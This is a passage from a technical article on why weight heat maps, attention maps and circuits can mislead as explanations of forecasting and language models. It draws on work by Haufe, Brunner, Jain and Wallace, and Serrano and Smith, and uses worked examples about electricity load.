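Suppose that each hour's load, measured from its average, is 0.9 times the previous hour's load plus noise. The load two hours earlier has a correlation of 0.81 with the current load, but its coefficient in the best forecast is zero because it adds no information once the previous hour's load is known. So a blank cell in a picture of the weights doesn't mean that the lag is unrelated to the target.

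Negative coefficients are easier to misread. A sensible forecast for the next hour takes yesterday's load at the same hour and adds however much the latest hour exceeded its own counterpart yesterday:

$$\hat{y}_t = y_{t-24} + (y_{t-1} - y_{t-25})$$

The load 25 hours back gets a coefficient of $-1$. On a map with red for positive and blue for negative, it would be bright blue, next to a bright red cell at 24 hours. But high load 25 hours ago goes with high load now, as expected for two nearby hours on successive days. The coefficient is negative because the model subtracts that reading from the latest one to remove yesterday's level.

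Zeng and colleagues use their plot of the weights to argue that traffic has a weekly cycle. The autocorrelation confirms this, but the weights alone are not enough to show it, because a model can give a small coefficient to a lag with a strong correlation and a large one to a lag with none.

### An input that carries no signal

The purest case is the suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but helps to cancel noise in another input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use a two-input version:

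$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{s} = x_1 - x_2$$

Suppose the utility wants to know the load of a city's households, $s$. One meter records the combined load of the households and a steelworks, $s + d$, and a second meter records the steelworks alone, $d$. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the best weights are $w = (1, -1)$. A heat map of the weights' absolute values would show two equally bright cells, although the steelworks reading by itself contains no information about the households if the two loads vary independently.

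Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for brain imaging in 2014, which other researchers call Haufe's transformation or the pattern. It multiplies the weights by the covariance of the inputs and divides by the variance of the output:

$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x)\,w}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

Let $\text{Var}(s) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(d) = 4$. Then $x_1$ has variance 5, $x_2$ has variance 4 and their covariance is 4, so

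$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output is $s$, which has variance 1, so the division changes nothing. The pattern is 1 for the household signal's meter and 0 for the steelworks meter.

Brain researchers now use this routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights can highlight brain areas that have no relevant activity and only help cancel correlated noise. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* gives the simpler reason that an electrode recording large voltages can get a small weight just because its numbers are large. This scale effect matters less for lags of one load series, which share a unit and have similar variance, than for a model that mixes megawatts with degrees.

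### Does the model use the second meter?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude from such cases that even simple linear models mislead people about which inputs matter. They want methods to call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues for the same condition, but acknowledges that inputs without this association can significantly reduce a model's error. Raw weights, gradients and many other popular scores fail the condition.

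The model does use $x_2$, so the pattern's 0 does not mean that a utility could disconnect the steelworks meter without losing accuracy. Replacing the $x_2$ reading with its average changes the forecast to $s + d$, which has a mean squared error of 4. Always predicting the average household load would give an error of only 1. Retraining without the steelworks meter helps, but the best forecast from $x_1$ alone still has an error of 0.8, compared with zero when both meters are used.

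Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what several methods do in a related problem with two classes and correlated noise. The pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, but the gradient doesn't, and neither do scores that measure how much the error rises when an input is switched off or its values are shuffled. Wilming and colleagues count this against those methods. But one would also expect the error to rise when an input is missing if the model depends on it, so the same algebra supports the reply that these scores show what the model uses.

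Haufe and colleagues concede that removing a suppressor inevitably hurts performance, and say this is why erasure tests can't settle whether an explanation is correct. They also question what it means for a model to "use" an input at all. If the steelworks doubles its consumption, both meters rise together and the forecast doesn't change. The forecast changes only if someone edits the second reading and leaves the first alone, so the model responds to the meter but not to the steelworks.

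Much of the disagreement is about whether to explain the model or the data, and Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different answers. The reply is right about how a forecaster makes its predictions, since the weights $(1, -1)$ correctly describe the computation. But Haufe and colleagues are right to object to inferences about the data from bright cells, which forecasting papers also make.

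For a linear forecaster fitted by least squares, the pattern can be computed from the training data alone, which weakens it as an explanation of the model. The fitted weights are $w = \text{Cov}(x)^{-1}\text{Cov}(x, y)$. Multiplying them by $\text{Cov}(x)$ cancels the inverse and leaves $\text{Cov}(x, y)$, the covariance of each past reading with the target. For a single load series, the "corrected" heat map is therefore the autocovariance up to a scale factor. The pattern can also highlight readings that the model ignores. If load repeats exactly every day and the model copies Sunday's readings, the pattern gives Thursday, Friday and Saturday the same scores as Sunday, even though their coefficients are zero.

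Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe another limit of taking inputs one at a time. Suppose two inputs are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random and the target is their product. Neither input alone carries any information about the target, but together they determine it. A score based on single associations would therefore rate both as useless. (Their printed example uses 0 and 1 instead of $\pm 1$, but with those values each input does carry some information.)

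When an attribution method considers inputs together, suppressors again receive importance. In Martin and Haufe's example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is on average 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 on an empty stomach points to diabetes, while the same reading after 100 grams of carbohydrate is normal. Ordinary Shapley values therefore score a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader might take to mean that eating one protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe's alternative gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a diagram of what causes what. A utility may be able to draw one for two meters, but it would be much harder to draw one for 96 correlated readings of the same load.

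### Filters

A convolutional filter is a linear map too, with the same few coefficients at every hour, so all of this applies to it. It also allows a more useful plot than the coefficients themselves. A filter with coefficients $w_0, \dots, w_k$ turns a sine wave into a sine wave of the same frequency, and the frequency response gives the change in size and timing:

$$H(f) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{k} w_\tau \, e^{-2\pi i f \tau}$$

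Here $f$ is the number of cycles per hour and $|H(f)|$ is the factor by which the filter multiplies the wave's height. For the filter $(1, -1)$, which computes the change from one hour to the next, $|H(f)| = 2|\sin \pi f|$. This filter removes a constant load, shrinks a daily wave of 100 megawatts to 26, and doubles the height of a wave that flips between high and low every hour.

DLinear's moving average is also a filter, and its response makes the names of the two branches misleading. Away from the ends of the window, a 25-hour average lets through 4 per cent of a daily sine wave but 96 per cent of a weekly one. On hourly data, the "trend" matrix therefore receives nearly all of the weekly wave, and readers who look for weekly seasonality only in the "seasonal" map are checking the wrong matrix.

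A filter's frequency response describes how it would change a wave of each frequency, whether or not the data contain that frequency. If a frequency is absent from the training series, gradient descent leaves the response there at its starting value, for the same reason that it doesn't change the difference between the weights on identical days. A tall peak in the plot may therefore come from the initial weights. Multiplying the response at each frequency by the strength of that frequency in the data removes such peaks.

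Comparing filters within a network is harder, because many sets of filters produce the same output. Suppose a layer is followed by the common nonlinearity $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. If one filter and its constant are multiplied by 10, and the coefficients that the next layer applies to its output are divided by 10, the forecast stays the same because $\text{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. But the filter is now ten times as bright in the picture. Without a nonlinearity, the factor can also be negative, which swaps red and blue. The order of the filters is arbitrary too. Eight filters can be arranged in 40,320 ways, and each arrangement gives the same forecast if the next layer is rearranged to match. Having the largest coefficients therefore doesn't show that filter 3 matters most, and filter 3 in one training run need not correspond to filter 3 in another. A fair comparison has to include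 the outgoing coefficients and match filters by what they do.

Interpreting a filter's weights also requires checking what the filter slides over. *LiNo* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a forecaster around a component called a learnable autoregressive model, run as a convolution. The model first converts each series into a vector of learned features, and the filter runs along those features. Despite the component's name, then, its fifth coefficient doesn't refer to the load five hours ago or to any other particular hour.

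### Filter and signal in deep networks

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended Haufe's idea from linear models to every neuron of a deep network. They distinguish the filter, which is how a neuron extracts something from its input, from the signal, which is what it extracts. In the two-meter example, the signal lies in the direction $(1, 0)$ and the disturbance in the direction $(1, 1)$, and the weights $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular to the disturbance. If the second meter recorded only half of the steelworks, the disturbance would point along $(1, 0.5)$ and the weights would have to be $(1, -2)$. The second cell would then be twice as bright, although nothing about the households had changed. Weights and signal line up when the noise is independent and equally strong in every input, because there is no such disturbance to cancel, but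 neighbouring hours of load are very far from meeting that condition.

Their method, PatternNet, estimates each neuron's signal direction from data as $a = \text{Cov}(x, y)/\text{Var}(y)$, where $x$ is the neuron's input and $y$ is its output before the nonlinearity. A refined version makes separate estimates for inputs that activate the neuron and inputs that don't. They tested it on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear formula could still recover the neuron's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the less of the output the formula can recover. In the first layer, the filter's own direction removed some of the information. In higher layers it did little better than a random direction, while the directions estimated from data did far better.

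Then they ran an erasure test on the whole network, replacing patches of each image with their average colour in the order that a heat map ranked them. Following the refined version's ranking lowered the network's confidence fastest, by a wide margin. The plain linear pattern did worse than the filter-based map, even though it had captured the neurons' signals better. As in the example of the two meters, finding the signal in the data is a different task from predicting which erasures will affect the network most. Gjølbye and colleagues later reported that PatternNet has weaknesses on image benchmarks with non-linear suppressors.

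The first-layer result fits the mathematics, although VGG-16 is not a forecaster and its numbers may not carry over to one. A first-layer filter acts on the readings themselves, so its frequency response has a definite meaning in hours and megawatts. A filter in a later layer acts on the outputs of other filters, whose scale, sign and order may be arbitrary, so a reader can learn very little about the load from a plot of its coefficients alone.

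## Mathematical evidence: why an attention weight differs from an input's influence

A coefficient in a linear forecaster multiplies a reading, and the product is added directly to the forecast. An attention weight multiplies a vector that the model has computed from a position, and the product then passes through several more operations. Each of these operations can make the position's effect on the forecast differ from its share in the heat map.

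### From weight to forecast

Suppose the utility's forecaster is a Transformer that treats each of the 96 hours as a position. If $x_t$ is the vector at hour $t$ when it enters an attention layer, the vector that leaves the layer is, apart from normalisation,

$$z_t = x_t + \sum_j \sum_\tau \alpha_{t\tau}^{(j)} \, x_\tau W_V^{(j)} W_O^{(j)}$$

For each head $j$, $W_V^{(j)}$ turns the vector at hour $\tau$ into a value vector, and the output projection $W_O^{(j)}$ converts the result back to the length of $x_t$.

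An attention map does not show the size of the value vectors. For example, a head whose values are single numbers might put a weight of 0.9 on Sunday at 18:00, where the value is 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on Friday at 18:00, where the value is 5. Sunday would then contribute 0.09 to the head's output and Friday 0.5, or 85 per cent of the total, despite its smaller weight.

Whether Friday also matters more in an erasure test depends on how the test removes an hour. Setting an hour's value to zero changes the output by 0.5 for Friday and by 0.09 for Sunday. But blocking an hour before the softmax raises the other hour's weight to 1. The output then rises from 0.59 to 5 without Sunday and falls only to 0.1 without Friday, so Sunday matters more in this test, in agreement with the ranking by weight.

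Editing a reading changes its key as well as its value, and so changes the weights themselves. If $s_\tau$ is the score from which the softmax computes hour $\tau$'s weight, the head's output $h_t$ responds at the rate

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_\tau} = \alpha_{t\tau}\,(v_\tau - h_t)$$

In the example, this is $-0.44$ for Sunday and $0.44$ for Friday. The two hours have equally strong effects by this route, although one has nine times the weight of the other.

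The output projection can shrink or discard a large value vector, and the layer then adds up the results from all heads. If one head adds 0.5 to a component and another subtracts 0.5, their contributions cancel, even if both heads' attention maps show a bright cell. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that no later layer can recover each head's contribution from the sum alone.

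The term $x_t$ is the residual path, which carries a position's own vector past attention unchanged. Each row of an attention map adds up to 1, however little the layer adds to that vector. If a component of $x_t$ is 20 and attention adds 0.59 to it, the map shows only how the layer weighted the positions in making a 3 per cent adjustment.

Later layers can then block a contribution or pass it on. If the input to a ReLU unit would be $-2$ without Friday's 0.5, adding the 0.5 leaves the output at zero, but if the input would be 3, adding it raises the output from 3 to 3.5.

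Finally, after one attention layer, the vector at Sunday 18:00 contains information from other hours, so a weight of 0.9 on that position in the second layer applies to a mixture of hours. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT, a Transformer language model. A word's contribution to the vector at its own position fell steadily with depth, though it usually remained the largest single contribution. Most of the rest came from nearby words. A high weight in a deep layer may therefore still be a fair guide to the influence of the input at that position, but a heat map of the weights can't show when it is.

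### Different weights, same output

Suppose Saturday and Sunday at 18:00 have the same value vector $v$. Then

$$0.9v + 0.1v = v = 0.1v + 0.9v$$

If one attention map gives Saturday a weight of 0.9 and Sunday 0.1, and another map swaps those weights, the head's output is identical when both days have the same value. Periodic series come close to this case because hours at the same point in the cycle have similar readings. The keys of those hours would normally match too, but most Transformers add a code for each hour's position in the window. If the keys retain that code and the values drop it, the weights can differ while the values match. Real days are never exactly equal, so swapping the weights changes the output slightly. With values of 3.00 for Saturday and 3.05 for Sunday, the output changes from 3.005 to 3.045.

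Brunner and colleagues prove a general version. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Stack the value vectors, after the output projection, as the rows of a matrix $T$, with one row for each of the $d_s$ positions. If $A$ is the attention matrix, the head contributes $AT$. The rank of $T$ is at most the head size $d_v$, the length of a value vector. When there are more positions than that, some rows are combinations of others, and there are non-zero matrices $\tilde{A}$ with

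$$(A + \tilde{A})\,T = AT$$

The new weights must also be positive and add up to 1. Fixing the sum removes one more degree of freedom, so the condition becomes $d_s - d_v > 1$. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. When nearly all the weight is on one position, though, the weights can change very little.

Different attention weights can give the same output, even with only three hours and a head size of 1. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 2, although the middle hour is the brightest cell in the first map and the darkest in the second. For the utility's 96 hours and a head size of 16, the weights in a row can change in at least 79 independent directions without affecting the output. If the window is instead split into 12 patches of eight hours, no such direction is guaranteed.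 Periodic data can still allow different weights to give the same output, even when the head is large. If load repeats exactly every day and the values ignore position, the 96 hours have only 24 distinct value vectors, so weight can move between the same hour on different days without changing the output.

A trained model computes one particular set of attention weights, which anyone can read off. The theorem shows that other weights would have given the same output, which undermines the inference from a bright cell in an attention map to an important hour. It does not show that the model could have produced those other weights, a separate question that researchers have studied by searching for them in trained language classifiers. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues considered only the step in which weights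 multiply values. The weights are computed from queries and keys, and short key vectors limit which grids of weights a head can produce.

The ambiguity is also limited to a single window. In the Saturday and Sunday example, raising Sunday's value by 1 while holding the weights fixed changes the output by 0.9 under one set of weights and by 0.1 under the other. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a related result, that heads using different rules to score positions cannot produce the same outputs on all possible inputs. Testing a model on many edited windows can therefore distinguish explanations that fit a single window equally well.

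Unlike attention weights, the query and key matrices are learned parameters, so heat maps of them do show learned weights. But the scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so one can rotate both together without changing anything else. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $D^2$ free directions among the $2DE$ query and key parameters of a head of size $D$ on vectors of length $E$. For $D = 16$ and $E = 128$, that is 256 of 4,096. The fraction is small, but a rotation changes nearly every cell in both heat maps, so the brightness of a single cell means very little.

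### Corrected attention maps

Brunner and colleagues propose plotting effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that $T$ cancels. In BERT, where the head size is 64, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew to 128. In the middle layers, raw attention had a large peak on the marker that separates sentences. The peak vanished in effective attention, which means it had no effect on the output, though many readers of the raw map would have tried to explain it.

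Effective attention is unique, but it is hard to interpret because its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. In the three-hour example, it is about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for both sets of weights, which only ranks the hours by their values. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant called "efficient" attention, which is also unique but has weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

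A more direct repair comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They replace the weight $\alpha$ with the length of the weighted vector,

$$\|\alpha f(x)\|$$

where $f(x)$ is the value vector after the output projection. For Sunday and Friday at 18:00, this gives 0.09 and 0.5, the actual contributions. It takes account of the value vectors and the output projection at almost no cost, and anyone who prints attention from a forecaster could print these lengths instead. But a length has no direction. Two hours that contribute $+3$ and $-3$ both look important, although together they add nothing. The lengths also still favour one of two identical days, and they describe a single layer, so they say nothing about how later layers treat the contribution or what the position had already absorbed from other hours.

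Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, address the mixing. Their rollout method combines the maps of all $L$ layers. In the form that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives, it averages the heads in each layer to get $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, adds the residual path as an identity matrix, and multiplies:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

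Suppose a two-layer model takes two hours as input, and both layers have attention rows of (0.8, 0.2) for the earlier hour and (0.6, 0.4) for the later one. The last layer's map suggests that the later hour's output depends mostly on the earlier hour. Rollout treats half of each vector as bypassing attention at every layer, so it assigns 0.48 of that output to the earlier hour and 0.52 to the later one.

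Their other method, attention flow, treats the layers as a network of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights, and computes the maximum flow from each input to a given output position. Flow tends to spread importance over several well-attended inputs, while rollout is more focused. On language models, both methods correlated better than raw attention did with input gradients and with scores from blanking out words. This is useful support because neither comparison measure is based on attention weights, but raw attention is an easy baseline to beat. Flow is also slow, and *AtMan* (2023), which presents a method based on perturbing attention, rules it out for large language models.

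Neither rollout nor flow uses the value vectors, the output projection or the feed-forward layers. Rollout splits each update equally between attention and the residual by convention, so it would assign half of the update to attention even in the example where attention made a 3 per cent adjustment. Both methods also use only positive numbers, so they can't show contributions cancelling.

Rollout also doesn't account for which output is being explained. If a forecaster computes all 24 predictions from the same final vectors, rollout gives the same map for the 01:00 forecast as for the 18:00 forecast. *AtMan* reports an average precision of 23.1 for rollout on a question-answering dataset, against 73.7 for its own method. That comparison uses human labels, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness, and Abnar and Zuidema did not design rollout for the type of model tested. *Interior interpretability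 with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to Transformers that predict a number. It states that "influence" there refers only to what the rollout calculation encodes, not to how the model's hidden vectors evolve, and captions in forecasting papers would benefit from the same warning.

### Matching brackets

The ambiguity might matter little in practice if training tended to settle on one sensible attention pattern for each task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested this on Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". They limited how deep the nesting could go and trained models to predict the next bracket. After "[()", for example, the only closing bracket allowed next is "]". A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets and look at the top one. Earlier researchers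 had found attention heads that concentrate on that bracket.

Their theorem concerns Transformers with two layers, in which the first layer supplies a vector $e$ that depends only on a bracket's type and depth. Let $o$ and $c$ be an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be any two closing brackets that might serve as the query. Under some technical conditions, a model that predicts perfectly at every length must satisfy

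$$(e_o - e_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q \,(e_{q_1} - e_{q_2}) = 0$$

and, given suitable value vectors and a large enough final network, this is also sufficient. In words, the gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every query.

A completed pair of brackets has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions have to cancel. Suppose the opening bracket always gets twice the closing bracket's weight. The pair cancels if the closing bracket's value vector points the opposite way and is twice as long. If the ratio of weights varied with the query, no fixed value vectors could make the pair cancel for every query. Any remainder, however small, would add up over thousands of completed pairs and outweigh the contribution of the one bracket that is still open.

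The condition lets the model divide its attention between different pairs in any way, including uniformly, with the same weight on every bracket. When Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed as uniform, accuracy was above 99 per cent. That accuracy came entirely from the value vectors and later layers, and the heat map was a plain grey block.

They also trained models without constraining their attention, using two types of bracket and strings of length less than 28. All the models reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not have the stack-like pattern. They then trained each architecture from 40 random starts and averaged the squared difference between pairs of attention maps on a test string of 16 brackets. The average was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps. It fell to 0.24 when they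 fixed the first layer in the minimal form that the theorem assumes. The architecture therefore strongly affects how much the maps vary, so a figure from bracket models can't be applied to a forecaster.

These models were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not fully learned the rule. Some of the variety may come from different imperfect solutions, but the theorem shows that perfect solutions vary too.

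A tidy attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, and it did so with over 96 per cent accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets, a pattern that looks meaningful but does not help with copying. The model can copy through the residual path without using attention. A forecasting model that repeats yesterday's load might use the residual path in a similar way.

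They acknowledge that their results still allow readable patterns to emerge, though perhaps not often. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) gives an example. Several ways of dividing attention fit its synthetic task equally well, including some that spread the weights widely, but training consistently found the sparse one. Showing that alternatives exist is therefore not enough to predict which pattern training will find, so this has to be checked for each kind of model and task.

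### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain more than a single map. They look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that reproduces some behaviour, and try to work out what each part computes. Since 2025, several teams have asked whether a behaviour has only one such explanation.

Even a very small network can have many explanations that fit its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several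 tasks at once reduced the number, so toy networks with spare capacity may exaggerate the problem.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, when it had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They searched for circuits using a penalty for reusing connections, and found two that were each 100 per cent accurate but shared only 4.1 per cent of their connections. They also prove that such pairs must exist under mild assumptions, because a large network has so many subsets of connections that some add up to nearly the same result. But the overlap figure makes the circuits look more independent than they are. From the connections that 20 circuits shared, they isolated three. Removing all three from the full model cut accuracy to 31 per cent, while removing any one of them had almost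 no effect.

Redundancy of this kind also appears among individual neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, overwrote groups of 12 neurons in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference on their own, so it would be wrong to call either subset the mechanism.

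Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect a difference in small models that used separate parts for two rules, which strengthens the evidence that the five language models don't handle rare words in a special way.

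In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small Transformers to predict the next state of a four-state random process, a task close to forecasting. Their weights had almost nothing in common. But in each model, Schiffman found a three-dimensional part of the hidden vectors that was both necessary and sufficient for the task, and the three parts carried nearly identical information in different coordinates. Comparing heat maps of the weights would have missed what the models shared.

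Looking for shared computations behind different weights can produce uninformative matches. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation from the network's hidden vectors to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. They got a perfect match even from language models with random weights. The problem does not arise in this form if the translation must be linear, as it is for Schiffman's cores. Quantities that are uniquely determined may also be hard to understand. Dhor and Chen (2026) prove in *Intrinsic Structure* that data can determine a set of numbers describing how a language model's vectors change from layer to layer. But the directions associated with those numbers predicted the effects of switching off attention heads less well than ordinary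 principal components did.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish at all. For a given claim, let $D^*$ be the information per trial that separates the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials will help. Otherwise, an experiment that is sure to confirm a true claim, with a chance of at most $\alpha$ of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

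$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.1$, that is 30. They construct two networks with identical outputs for every input but different internal wiring, so tests of inputs and outputs alone can never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Whether a claim is true also depends on its wording. He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about language models, many of them in the form "some set of at most $k$ heads is enough". If any of five different pairs of heads were enough for the utility's model to handle the daily cycle, a claim in that form would still be true, but the claim that heads 3 and 5 are the only such pair would be false.

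## Controlled experiments on language classifiers

Algebra shows that an attention weight can differ from an input's influence, but not how often this happens in trained models. From 2019 to 2022 researchers tested this mostly on models that label text, for example by classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Text is convenient because researchers can easily delete words and check whether the label changes.

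In most of these experiments a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ at each word, called a hidden state. One attention layer then weights the hidden states, and a final layer turns their sum into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ holds learned coefficients and $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. All the model's information about the text must pass through this one sum, so attention should be easier to interpret here than in a Transformer with many layers. But each $h_t$ also contains information from other words, which makes the attention harder to interpret. The Temporal Fusion Transformer has the same weakness because it also has an LSTM before its attention layer.

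### Agreement with other measures, and a search for other weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention explains predictions, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on seven binary classification tasks, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

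To test the first idea, they compared attention with gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so they agreed on about 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On messages about hockey or baseball, $\tau$ was only about 0.1.

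Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM was lowering $\tau$, because the model computes attention from LSTM states that mix many words, while the heat map assigns each weight to a single word. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, $\tau$ rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews and 0.81 on hospital notes about anaemia.

A long review contains dozens of words that hardly matter, and their nearly arbitrary ranking lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The choice of measure still makes a large difference. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the few large weights, and found an average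 of 0.80 between attention and gradients for an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews. A reader who only wants to know which few words stood out would judge attention more favourably by that figure than by 0.37.

To test the second idea, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, where the model had put a lot of weight on "waste", shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights as far as possible from the original that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

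$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde{\alpha}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \log\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \tilde{\alpha}_t \log\frac{\tilde{\alpha}_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \tilde{\alpha}_t}{2}$$

which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts the search got close to 0.69. In the negative review it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01.

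A clear exception was a task that used hospital discharge summaries to identify patients with diabetes. When the model had predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace's explanation was that a few words are nearly conclusive evidence of the disease, so moving attention away from them removes the basis for the prediction. They also conceded that their search proves only that other weights exist, and that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce them.

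### Removing words in ranked order

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower bar. They ignored whatever the encoder had done to the words and tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their effect on the decision. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating, with five or ten possible labels. To remove a state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. If $c$ is the original weighted sum and $c'$ the new one, a little algebra gives

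$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(c - h_i)$$

A large weight amplifies the effect of removing a state, but the effect also depends on how far the state is from the weighted average. If all the states are nearly the same, removing any of them changes little.

Some of the models attended to whole sentences, of which a document typically had ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents neither removal changed the label, and in another 8 to 12 per cent only removing the top sentence did. A sentence can contribute a great deal to a decision even if removing it leaves the label unchanged, because other sentences may support the same label. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each identify the topic.

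To deal with this redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed states in ranked order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, with the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. Attention often beat the random order. But in each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of these models, it needed fewer in more than half of all documents.

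The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it measures how the winning label's probability responds to each attention weight, including the direction. A sentence that is evidence against the winning label can have a high attention weight, and removing it only raises that label's probability. The result is therefore good evidence that attention is a poor guide to which sentences a decision depends on, but weaker evidence that the highlighted sentences had no effect.

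Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder. With recurrent encoders, they often had to remove a large part of the text before the label changed, even from models that attended to hundreds of words. With convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, the label changed sooner. Without any encoder it changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with their word-by-word encoder, so two different tests now suggested that the encoder was a large part of the problem. Serrano and Smith cautioned that they had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention, which Transformers use.

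### The reply: weights belong to a model

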